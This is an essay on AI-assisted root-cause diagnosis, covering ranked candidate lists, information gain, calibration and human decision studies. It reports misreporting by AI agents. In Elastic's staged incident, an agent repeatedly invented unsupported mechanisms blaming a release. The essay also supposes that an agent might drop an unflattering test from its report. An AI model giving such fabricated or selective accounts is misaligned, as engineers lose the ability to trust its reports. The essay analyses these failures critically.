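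The engineer can't get the number for the last row from any of this or from the other rows. It depends on how often lists like this one miss the cause and on what the missing causes would have looked like. If the engineer had guessed 0% instead of 60% for the equal failure rates, the unlisted cause would have ended at 0%, and a guess of 100% would have put it at 31%. If the engineer had started the unlisted cause at 40% instead of 15%, it would have ended at 50%, ahead of everything on the list. The best guide is probably a record of past investigations that shows how often the confirmed cause was missing from the first list.

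New evidence can still change the probability of an unlisted cause. Suppose the shop's help pages, which the release did not touch and which use neither exchange rates nor the database, start failing too. If the probability of this is 2% under each listed cause and 30% under an unlisted one, the probability of an unlisted cause rises from 21% to 80%. When an observation is unlikely under every listed cause, the AI should stop ranking them and think of more.

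### When a model can only pick from the list

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test environment that injects faults into a live online service for AI systems to diagnose. Four of the same researchers then worked on *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), which used Jev, a model that can only choose among options it receives, and no text-writing model.

An ordinary program first collects the state of every component and summarises the signs of trouble. Jev picks the component where the failure probably started. The program gathers more detail on that component and numbers the findings. Jev then decides whether the component is the origin of the failure, was affected by it or is unrelated to it, and picks the finding that best shows what went wrong. If the evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, the program moves on to another candidate. Otherwise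 it writes the report.

In one fault, a component kept running out of memory. Its settings allowed each copy 256 megabytes, but new copies got only 16 because a rule that edits settings at start-up was changing the limit. The collecting program detected the mismatch and found the matching rule. When asked what kind of object contained the fault, Jev chose the technical name for such a rule from the options. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the program did much of the diagnostic work in this case. Jev could not have answered correctly if the program had not offered that option, however clear the evidence was.

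The researchers ran 21 faults five times each. All 105 runs ended with a diagnosis, and 80 of the diagnoses passed, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the judge. The median run took 14.6 seconds. Sixteen faults passed all five times and the other five failed all five times, so running the same pipeline again never turned a failed diagnosis into one that passed. If every run had a 76% chance of passing, only about a quarter of the faults would have passed all five times, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the fault. The failures could come from options or evidence missing from the program's lists, or from an error that Jev repeats whenever it sees the same input. The pass rates aren't enough to tell which.

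Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested what happens when the right answer is missing. They gave the same version of Jev and several other models 70 written cases, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. In 18 of the cases, the correct diagnosis was not among the candidates, so every answer was wrong. Six of the nine set-ups still gave at least one of these answers a probability of 90% or more.

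Adding "None of the above" to the options helped little. GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate model in the study, never chose it. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases where it was the correct answer. A small model called Laya chose it in 9 of those 18, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was on the list. So the ranking needs a row for an unlisted cause, but adding one isn't enough, because a model may not use it.

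Lists of candidate explanations also often omit the possibility that nothing is wrong. In *Causely* (2026), a study by a company that sells diagnostic software, somebody asked the coding agent Codex for the root cause of an incident that had not occurred. Codex found some refused connections in the checkout's logs and traced them to a restart 74 minutes earlier. According to the study, a tool that could return "no active root cause" gave the agent a basis for concluding that there was no incident.

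### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

The engineer chose to compare the two versions before knowing how the comparison would turn out. The usual measure of whether such a choice is good is the *expected information gain*, the amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a list of probabilities p is

entropy = sum of p × log₂(1 ÷ p)

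Entropy is zero bits when one cause is certain and two bits when four causes are equally likely. The engineer's original list has an entropy of 1.785 bits.

The comparison could have gone two ways. With a probability of 0.57 the versions would have failed at different rates, the release would have risen to 83%, and the entropy would have fallen to 0.869 bits. With a probability of 0.43 they would fail equally often, as they did, which leaves 1.762 bits. The expected gain is therefore

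1.785 − (0.57 × 0.869 + 0.43 × 1.762) = 0.53 bits

Suppose the engineer had opened the error log instead. Every line records that the checkout returned error 500, which all the candidates predict equally well. The expected gain is therefore zero, and although reading more lines may feel like progress, it would not help the engineer tell the candidates apart.

The result the engineer got reduced the entropy by only 0.02 bits, but it was still very useful because it displaced a wrong cause from the top of the ranking. Entropy measures how widely belief is spread across the causes, not which cause is most likely. An operator who judges a test by how much uncertainty it removes would call this one a failure, and an agent trained to look decisive might well leave it out of the report.

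After the comparison, the best next test is one that distinguishes between stale exchange rates and the database as the cause. The engineer could look up how old the rates are. Suppose there is a 95% chance of finding them too old if they caused the errors, and a 5% chance otherwise. This test has an expected information gain of 0.70 bits on the new list, and finding that the rates are too old would raise the probability that they caused the errors to 93%.

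### The order of the checks

A very informative test may take an hour. When only one fault is present and each check settles one candidate for good, a simple rule for ordering the checks is to divide each candidate's probability by the time its check takes and start with the highest result.

The proof needs only two neighbouring checks, A and B, which have probabilities *a* and *b* of finding the cause and take *s* and *t* minutes. Swapping them doesn't affect how long the engineer waits for any other candidate. If A goes first, B's answer comes *s* minutes later, which matters only if B finds the cause, so the expected delay is *b* × *s*. If B goes first, the expected delay is *a* × *t*. A should therefore go first when *b* × *s* is smaller than *a* × *t*, or equivalently when *a* ÷ *s* is larger than *b* ÷ *t*. Any order that breaks this rule has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping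 them shortens the search on average, so the best order follows the rule throughout.

In the shop, another team runs the exchange-rate service, and getting an answer from it takes six minutes:

| Cause | Probability | Minutes to check | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database | 0.31 | 2 | 0.155 |
| Stale exchange rates | 0.42 | 6 | 0.070 |
| The release | 0.06 | 3 | 0.020 |

The engineer should check the database first, although the stale rates are more likely. In this order the checks take seven minutes on average, against eight in order of probability. (Both figures include the 21% of cases in which all three checks come back negative after eleven minutes.)

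Some faults do more harm per minute than others, and the same proof applies if the engineer multiplies each fault's probability by its harm per minute. Suppose a bug in the release would corrupt customers' orders and do ten times as much harm per minute as the other faults. Its score becomes 0.06 × 10 ÷ 3 = 0.20, and it moves to the top of the list. For the same reason, doctors first rule out an unlikely disease that could kill the patient.

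The rule doesn't apply to every kind of test. The comparison of versions gave evidence about all the candidates at once but didn't confirm or rule out any of them, and any method that clears candidates one at a time wouldn't work if two faults jointly caused the failure. For tests like these, choosing the one with the most expected information per minute is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest search.

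### Repairing before knowing

Sometimes the best check is a repair. Before the comparison, the engineer could have put the old version back on all the servers. Suppose this takes three minutes, and that finding a bug in the release by investigation would take twenty. If the release is guilty, rolling it back at once saves twenty minutes. If it is innocent, the attempt wastes three. The engineer should roll back when

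probability of the release × 20 > (1 − probability of the release) × 3

which holds for any probability above 13%. At 50% the engineer should act immediately, and at 6% it is better to keep looking. The cheaper the repair and the slower the diagnosis, the less certainty the engineer needs. Google teaches its engineers to restore service before they look for the root cause, and notes that newcomers often find this unsettling, especially those who used to develop products.

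This holds only for repairs the engineer can undo. If a release has already converted customers' records to a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. A rollback also destroys evidence. Once all the servers run the same version, nobody can compare the two versions, so it is worth saving the logs first.

### Elastic's staged incident

The software company Elastic ran a demonstration in July 2026 that closely resembles the shop's outage. It set up four small programs. One of them, an exchange-rate service, began rejecting about a third of its requests because its stored rates were too old. The failures spread to a pricing service and then to the checkout. In the same minute, a new release of the checkout went out and an unrelated search service started timing out.

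Elastic asked its default agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the root cause. The question mentioned both the release and the search problem. The agent did well at first. It named the exchange-rate service as the origin, quoted the error message about old rates and set the search problem aside. It also ranked its hypotheses, and one of them linked the failure to the release. Elastic ran the test three times and got a different link each time:

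- the release had caused a restart that lost the stored rates;
- it had introduced a new kind of request to the exchange-rate service;
- it had made code that used to tolerate old rates stop doing so.

The records supported none of these. The release had changed only the checkout, and the exchange-rate service had run the same older version throughout. When an agent names the same suspect in every run but keeps changing the mechanism, it probably settled on the suspect first and came up with the mechanism afterward. The agent's only evidence was that two things had happened in the same minute. Ranking the explanations did not stop the agent from inventing a link, and the link's place in the list made it look credible.

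Elastic then built a second agent with new instructions and new tools. Before testing any candidate, the agent had to write down at least three, including the one a human engineer would think of first. For each, it had to state what observation would prove the candidate wrong and then look for that observation. It was not allowed to dismiss a candidate just because another looked better. It had to list anything the data could not settle as a gap.

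The agent took 72 seconds. It found that the new version of the checkout failed in 27.2% of requests and the old one in 28.2%, with roughly 3,700 requests each, and it ruled out the release as the cause. Chance alone would produce a difference of that size about a third of the time. The agent also ruled out the search service, because none of the 2,043 failed checkout requests had involved it. It had weaker grounds for ruling out a database failure. The checkout's logs contained no database errors, but that is evidence only to the extent that such a failure would have left errors there. Among the gaps, the agent reported that the rates were already too old when the errors began, and that no log recorded when the updates had stopped, which the default agent had filled in with a made-up account.

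This is one staged incident, run by a vendor that knew the answer and had written a tool to expose the most likely mistake. Elastic also reports that an agent with the same new tools, but only a one-line instruction to help find root causes, still ruled out the release as the cause every time. So the discriminating test may have mattered more than the instruction to list three candidates.

The test works only if both versions are running at once. Elastic points out that after an instantaneous switch, no query could have separated a bad release from a coincidence. The test would also wrongly rule out a bad release that had damaged something both versions share, which is why the release in the shop kept a probability of 6%.

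### How well models' probabilities match the facts

In an AI system's report, the model supplies the probabilities, as the engineer did in the shop. They are calibrated if, among all the causes the model rates at 70%, about 70% turn out to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right in 60% of cases and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help distinguish its good diagnoses from its bad ones.

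The most useful recent figures come from medicine. In the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was on the list, Madrid-García and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol gave its answers an average probability of 81% and was right 77% of the time. All 23 answers to which it gave 90% or more were correct. That is a good result, but the sample is small. If each of those answers had a 90% chance of being right, all 23 would still be right about one time in eleven. Jev did worse, giving its answers an average probability of 66% but getting only 50% right. Its probabilities had matched its accuracy almost exactly on questions from a medical examination, so a vendor's calibration figures for one kind of problem are weak evidence of calibration on another.

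These figures leave out the 18 cases where none of the listed diagnoses was correct. Over all 70 cases, GPT-6 Sol was right 57% of the time, and any probability it gave to a listed diagnosis in those 18 went to a wrong one. Outages resemble the full set of 70 more than the other 52, because the cause of an outage may not be on the engineer's list.

Calibration may also be worst where a list is most useful. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was underconfident overall. It was right every time in most conditions, though its confidence was typically between 75% and 85%. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, its average confidence was 73% and it was right in only four of nine trials. Nine trials are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible, since a model can be well calibrated on average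 when underconfidence on easy cases offsets overconfidence on hard ones.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) comes closer to a real investigation. Models received the history of a patient with a disorder of the brain or nerves, requested scans one at a time, and after every step listed four diagnoses with probabilities that added up to 100%. The final score was the probability on correct or acceptable diagnoses minus the probability on unacceptable ones. The average over 13 models was −0.05, so the models placed slightly more than half of their probability on diagnoses that the judge considered unacceptable. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, placed about 23% there, but it was also the judge. It requested all the scans that doctors considered essential and then reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis in only 31% of the cases. Some of the error came from the format, because models had to divide the full 100%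 among four diagnoses and could not reserve any for other possibilities. These models are also older than GPT-6 Sol.

Agents that act as well as diagnose tend to be overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, whichever of three methods was used to ask for it. Its explanation is that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. Higher confidence did go with more success, so the numbers were still useful for ranking, but they had to be corrected against real outcomes before they could be used as probabilities.

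Some designers no longer rely on the model's stated confidence. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, had an average gap of 27.5 percentage points between stated probability and accuracy, and the gap was widest for the most dangerous conditions. It therefore does not present a probability as its main output, and it offers a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered test results. *ARGUS* (2026), an agent that diagnoses failures in online services, replaces the model's confidence with a label. A fixed rule computes the label from how many of the agent's tool calls succeeded and how many other sources contributed. An engineer can verify this label, but it measures how much evidence the agent collected, so it can be high even when the evidence does not favor one explanation over another.

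Rough probabilities are good enough for some decisions. In the shop, checking the exchange rates takes three times as long as checking the database, so the engineer should check the database first unless the rates are more than three times as likely to be at fault. That order would stay the same even if the 42% and the 31% were each wrong by ten points. The decision not to roll back is more sensitive to error. The release has a 6% probability of being at fault and the threshold for rolling back is 13%, so if the model had understated that probability by a factor of two and a half, the engineer would have wrongly decided against a rollback.

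## Whether people decide better when shown several explanations

Even a good list of possible causes helps little if the operator acts on the first one without reading the rest. Researchers have compared people who see several explanations with people who see one or none, in tasks such as estimating house prices, reading brain scans and fixing broken programs. The results conflict, partly because the experiments tested different kinds of list.

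### Evidence without a recommendation

The best-known proposal is in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, where the computer scientist Miller (2023) imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster tells you what to do and explains why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you bring up. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and three chose Bluster. Yet most AI systems that support decisions work like Bluster, because they recommend one answer and give reasons for it.

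Miller's example of the alternative is a program that helps doctors diagnose skin growths but never recommends a diagnosis. It highlights three of seven possible diseases as plausible, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program shows the evidence for (the growth is on the back, has scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against (it is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). The doctor can then look at another disease in the same way.

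Miller's proposal differs slightly from the candidate list for the online shop, which put the database first with a probability of 55%. He warns that showing probabilities may make people fixate on the most likely option, just as a recommendation does. Tests of his proposal therefore measure the effect of showing evidence for several hypotheses, and only indirectly the effect of ranking them.

He limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore. He also admits that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too. He cites a study by Rudolph (2003) that complicates the case for considering several ideas at once. Trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind didn't do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best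 decisions. If that holds for engineers, listing the evidence against each explanation may help more than listing extra explanations.

### House prices and incomes

Le and colleagues, whose weight-of-evidence software appeared in the previous section, tested the idea on 302 people. Each person used six facts, such as a house's age and location, to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, and divided 100 points among the three prices. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

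They graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a lower score is better.

| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence for a hidden prediction | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
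| The evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices made the best judgements and took no longer than the others, at about 18 minutes for the whole task. They followed the AI's mistakes much less often than people who saw a prediction, but rejected its correct answers slightly more often.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with showing only the prediction, showing the evidence for all three prices lowered agreement with the AI by 6.6 percentage points when it was right and by 20.6 points when it was wrong. If these rates stayed the same with a better AI, and everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one, the two effects would cancel out at an accuracy of 76%, because 0.76 × 6.6 is about equal to 0.24 × 20.6. Above that, people would get more answers right with only the prediction.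 The real break-even point is probably lower, since someone who rejects "low" can still wrongly choose "medium".

Showing all the evidence also did not help when the evidence was misleading. For one house with a high price, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, and everybody chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement in people's decisions. 375 people in Germany each estimated the probability that four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and part-time work. The group whose setup was closest to Miller's evaluative AI design had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against.

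| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but Miller's design had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. Only 63% of the people using that design opened the evidence every time. This is a concern for designs that keep the details of each hypothesis behind a button, as Google Cloud's does.

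However, the buttons can't fully explain why the result conflicts with Le's, because the group that saw all the evidence immediately also didn't improve significantly. The difference in payment can't fully explain it either, because a bigger reward should have made people study the evidence more. Kornowicz offered up to £6 for four good estimates, while Le and colleagues offered £2 for getting nine houses out of twelve right.

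Two other differences seem more important. The first is the number of possible answers. An income is either above the median or below it, so evidence for one answer is evidence against the other, and listing both hypotheses adds nothing to the pros and cons of a single recommendation. When a house has three possible prices, listing them all does add information, and an outage with four candidate causes is more like that case. The second difference is the AI's accuracy. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool, or 75%, which is almost exactly the accuracy at which Le's figures imply no gain. Kornowicz's experiment could also have missed a small effect, because each person made only four estimates and the experiment was planned to detect a medium-sized effect.

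In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups given different kinds of help, which is consistent with Kornowicz's earlier result. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

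The groups did differ in how much evidence they wanted before accepting that a theme was present. People who saw a recommendation wanted less than people without AI, including those who could also explore alternative interpretations next to the recommendation. People who saw only evidence kept the same standard as people without AI. So showing alternatives beside a recommendation may not remove its influence, which is a concern for ranked lists whose first entry reads like a recommendation. Benk and Miller call the recommendation's effect a hidden bias. But people without AI were strongly inclined to answer "no", and if missing a theme is as bad as seeing one that isn't there, the recommendation moved people's standard in the right direction.

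### Doctors with a list

Real diagnosis has more than two or three possible answers. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) had 297 family doctors diagnose nine simulated patients. Some worked alone. Others saw a list of possible diagnoses after reading why the patient had come but before asking any questions. The rest first gave a diagnosis, then saw which other diagnoses they could not yet rule out.

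The early list raised accuracy by about six percentage points compared with no list, and the late list made no significant difference. The early list didn't lead doctors to gather more information, so the improvement took little extra effort. In Basel, suggesting one wrong disease early had done great damage. An early list avoids committing the doctor to a single disease, though Kostopoulou and colleagues did not compare it with an early single suggestion.

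Language models can list possible diagnoses for unusual diseases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model called AMIE with 20 clinicians and 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians read each case, and each first listed possible diagnoses without help. Then one could use search engines and reference works, and the other could also question AMIE.

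| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Clinicians listed the correct diagnosis in about seven more cases per hundred with AMIE than with search, but ranked it first in only one more. They took about seven minutes per case with either tool. Part of the gain may come from longer lists, which averaged 7.6 entries with AMIE and 6.9 with search.

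A list with the right explanation in fifth place helps a doctor who can order tests for several diseases at once, but it is much less useful to an engineer who will restart only one server. The clinicians using AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone, so they seem to have left out or ranked lower some of its correct diagnoses.

McDuff's experiment compared a list with a search engine, so it didn't test whether a list works better than a single answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three outputs from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis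 with step-by-step reasoning.

Seeing a list of explanations raised people's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over working alone, and seeing a plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0, but both differences could be due to chance. Seeing step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points. Length doesn't explain the larger gain, because the reasoning averaged 189 words and the list 209.

The formats also differed in how often the AI was right. The step-by-step output gave the correct diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases. The list also included it in 16, but ranked it first in only 13, so in the other three the radiologist had to pick it out from below a wrong answer. The radiologists may have done better with the step-by-step output because the format itself helped them, or because its main diagnosis was correct more often. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the doctors' backgrounds, the difference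 between the step-by-step output and the list was no longer statistically significant.

One of the cases shows how a list can go wrong. A woman had a mass in an eye that had long been blind, and growths in her liver and spine. The cause was melanoma, a cancer, which had started in the eye, and the step-by-step answer gave that diagnosis. The list left out melanoma. It gave five other diagnoses, which were cancer spread from elsewhere, three other diseases of the eye socket, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It described four of the five as unlikely or less likely.

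LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, concluded that short answers and "unelaborated lists" can give doctors misplaced confidence. But every entry on these lists came with a reason, so adding a sentence per candidate is evidently not enough to prevent this. In a study of chest scans reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better explanations made readers reject fewer of the AI's correct suggestions but also accept more of its wrong ones. Expert readers were less likely to accept the wrong ones.

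### Programmers with a list

Programmers have had ranked lists for longer than most professions, from tools that use test results to score lines of code. For their 2011 paper *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso gave 34 graduate students two faulty programs, one of them the game Tetris, and gave some of the students a list of suspicious lines.

The list helped only the stronger programmers, and only on the easier bug. Moving the faulty line up or down the list made no significant difference. The students jumped to entries that looked promising instead of working through the list in order. When they reached the faulty line, they often failed to recognise it and carried on for another ten minutes on average. Their behaviour contradicted both assumptions behind the usual way of scoring such tools, that programmers inspect the lines from the top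 and that they recognise the bug when they see it.

*"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (Xia et al., 2016) later reported a more favourable result. Its 36 professional participants worked on 16 real bugs from open-source projects, and ranked lists saved them time even when the ranking was mediocre. The participants were more experienced and the bugs more varied than in Parnin and Orso's experiment, so this result probably applies better to working programmers.

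Kochhar and colleagues (2016) surveyed 386 practitioners for *Practitioners' Expectations on Automated Fault Localization*, and most said they would inspect no more than five entries in a list of suspected fault locations. In Smytzek and Zeller's study, the line that needed repair was usually not among the first five.

When a language model suggests a possible cause, it also explains the mechanism, which could help a programmer see why a line is wrong. This addresses the main weakness Parnin and Orso found, but it doesn't help when the explanation is plausible and the line is actually correct.

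### Lists that vary in length, and advisers who disagree

An AI can list more explanations when it is less sure. *Conformal prediction* is a method for doing this. The designer runs the AI on old cases with known answers and finds a cut-off score such that the options above it include the true answer in, say, 90% of cases. On a new case, the AI shows every option above the cut-off, whether that is one or six, so the reader can tell from the length of the list how unsure the AI is.

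Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared these variable-length sets with fixed-length lists that contained the true answer equally often. Their 600 participants did tasks such as naming the object in a photograph, and were more accurate with the variable-length sets. The 90% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones and the true answer is among the options the AI can name, and a bug that nobody has seen before meets neither condition.

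Another approach is to show a second answer only when the AI's confidence is low. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions ranged from expert science to spotting deception. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% for people without help.

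About two thirds of the gain came from questions the model answered correctly, on which people improved by 17.4 points. When the model's own answer was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The model alone scored 37.7%, and people shown two answers beat it by less than one question out of the 122 used for the comparison. The experiment had no group that saw only one answer, so the second answer may not have helped.

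A system can have an adviser argue for each of two answers instead of just listing them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked questions about a story to judges who could not read the full text. In one version, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted passages. In the other, a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with two advisers and 74% with one.

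Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human advisers with language models, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had found that a short exchange of opposing arguments did not help people, so the format matters.

The comparison by Michael and colleagues is the clearest evidence that hearing a rival explanation protects people from a persuasive wrong one, but the setting was favourable. There were only two answers, one was always correct, and each adviser could quote text that settled the matter. During an outage, one agent could argue well that the database failed and another that the network did, when the real cause is an expired password.

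### Readers don't notice what is missing

A reader who sees five plausible causes may assume that they cover almost everything. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this assumption in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with headings such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a final heading for all other problems. People estimated how often each caused the failure, and attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems".

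Another group saw the same diagram without three of the headings. The causes under those headings were still just as likely and now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that category should have risen to about 47%. The group estimated 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Hirt and Castellan later offered a milder interpretation. Some people may have remembered the missing causes but assigned them to the remaining headings, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. An operator who does this with a candidate list will still go to the wrong machine.

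This is a serious drawback of the candidate list because it affects both good and bad lists. In the online shop's table, "none of these" had a probability of 10%. If the AI has left out a common cause, the operator is unlikely to raise that figure unprompted. A single diagnosis can leave out the same cause, but it doesn't look like a survey of the possibilities.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

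Intelligence agencies have taught a formal version of the candidate list for decades. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, set out the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. For the shop's failed release, with one invented observation added, the table might look like this:

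| Evidence | Faulty release | Stale exchange rates | Failing database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkout returns error 500 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Old and new versions fail equally often | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The database answers test queries quickly | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The analyst checks each row for evidence that fits some hypotheses better than others. The error code fits all of them, so the analyst sets it aside. The analyst then tries to eliminate hypotheses, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it (here, stale exchange rates), not the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst reports how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence and what would change it.

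Analysis of Competing Hypotheses has the features that Chamberlin and Platt recommended, but trials have found little benefit. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced the tendency to favour an early idea only among people without experience in intelligence work. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known statistical answer. The analysts taught the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

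One likely reason is that "inconsistent" can mean almost impossible or only a little surprising, and counting marks treats both the same, whereas a weight of evidence would distinguish them. An AI could fill in the whole table without skipping steps and put numbers in the cells, but the operator would still have to combine them, and the analysts seem to have gone wrong at that step.

### The case for a single answer

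During an outage, customers can't pay while engineers read. In Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, which advises companies on handling incidents, says that evaluating an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than judging a colleague's brief assertion. Engineers know which colleagues are usually right, but they have no such history with an AI.

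A single answer is also easier to test, because the engineer can check one claim and ask for another if it fails. If the AI is usually right, a list can lead the engineer to abandon a correct diagnosis, as some of Le's participants did.

The best experiment under time pressure partly supports this view. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 timed cases of badly injured children. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. Sometimes they had no AI, sometimes a display that organised the findings as they came in, and sometimes the same display with a recommendation at the end.

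The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the display and a recommendation as without AI. The display alone had no significant effect. However, the results with and without the recommendation didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't prove that adding the recommendation helped.

There is further reason for doubt because the recommendation appeared only after the clinicians had heard the whole case, when most had already answered. It visibly turned a wrong decision into a right one in only 16 of 408 instances, yet accuracy was roughly ten points higher than without AI. Chance or the display may account for much of that gain. The display was not a list of hypotheses, so a good list might have done better.

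Mastrianni and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on time pressure, which had mixed results. Swaroop and colleagues found that people in a hurry answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came first rather than later. But Rastogi and colleagues found that people with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong prediction. Time pressure therefore makes a short answer more useful to an operator, but also makes the operator less likely to notice if it is wrong.

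A rough calculation shows when the extra reading is worthwhile. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, exploring the evidence took about 20 seconds longer than reading a recommendation. If a list also takes an engineer 20 extra seconds, and chasing a wrong cause wastes ten minutes, the list makes up for the reading time if it prevents one such chase in every 30 outages. If the list takes two minutes to read, it has to prevent one in every five.

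The argument for reporting only one explanation is mostly an argument against long reports. A report can start with the most likely cause and the safest action, then use one more line for the main alternative and the quickest test to tell the two causes apart. An engineer can read this in a few seconds. Even with a report this short, some people will reject a correct first explanation.

### Length, order, timing and confidence

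The trials offer some guidance on how long the list should be, but they don't establish a best length. Cresswell's participants did better when the list grew and shrank with the AI's uncertainty, and the radiologists gained little from a list fixed at five. Programmers say they look at no more than five. It seems sensible to list only causes supported by some evidence, which will often mean two or three.

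There is less evidence on whether the order of explanations matters. Moving the faulty line in the list had little effect on Parnin and Orso's students, who ignored the order anyway. An engineer reading three written explanations is more likely than those students to start at the top. Benk and Miller's results suggest that the first entry might work as a recommendation. If it does, it should be the one the operator should check first, which is not always the most probable one.

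The evidence on timing is clearer. A list helps most before the reader has formed an opinion. Kostopoulou's result supports this, and Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own diagnosis first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate. Deciding first also protects people from bad advice, so other researchers require it. When to show the list depends on whether seeing it early would widen or narrow the reader's view. In Mastrianni's study of emergencies, clinicians gave about half of their first answers after hearing only the ambulance report and the vital signs, so a list would have had to appear within moments to come before those answers.

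Confidence is the hardest part to display well, as a tool built by the software company Atlassian shows. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source software for cloud services, published the company's description of it. The tool ranks causes by calculation and does not need a language model to do so:

1. When users start having trouble, it finds the services involved, usually a few dozen out of hundreds.
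2. It looks for anomalies in each service's measurements, logs and traces separately.
3. It groups anomalies that occurred within about five minutes of each other.
4. In each group, it starts from the worst-affected service and works back through the services that one depends on, looking for trouble that began earlier.
5. It scores the groups and reports the best few as hypotheses.

Each hypothesis includes the suspected service, how the fault spread, the evidence at every step, a confidence score and a short explanation in plain language. The tool also merges repeats, so if the same chain of failures occurs 47 times in five minutes, the engineer sees one entry with a count instead of the 47 entries an earlier version would have produced.

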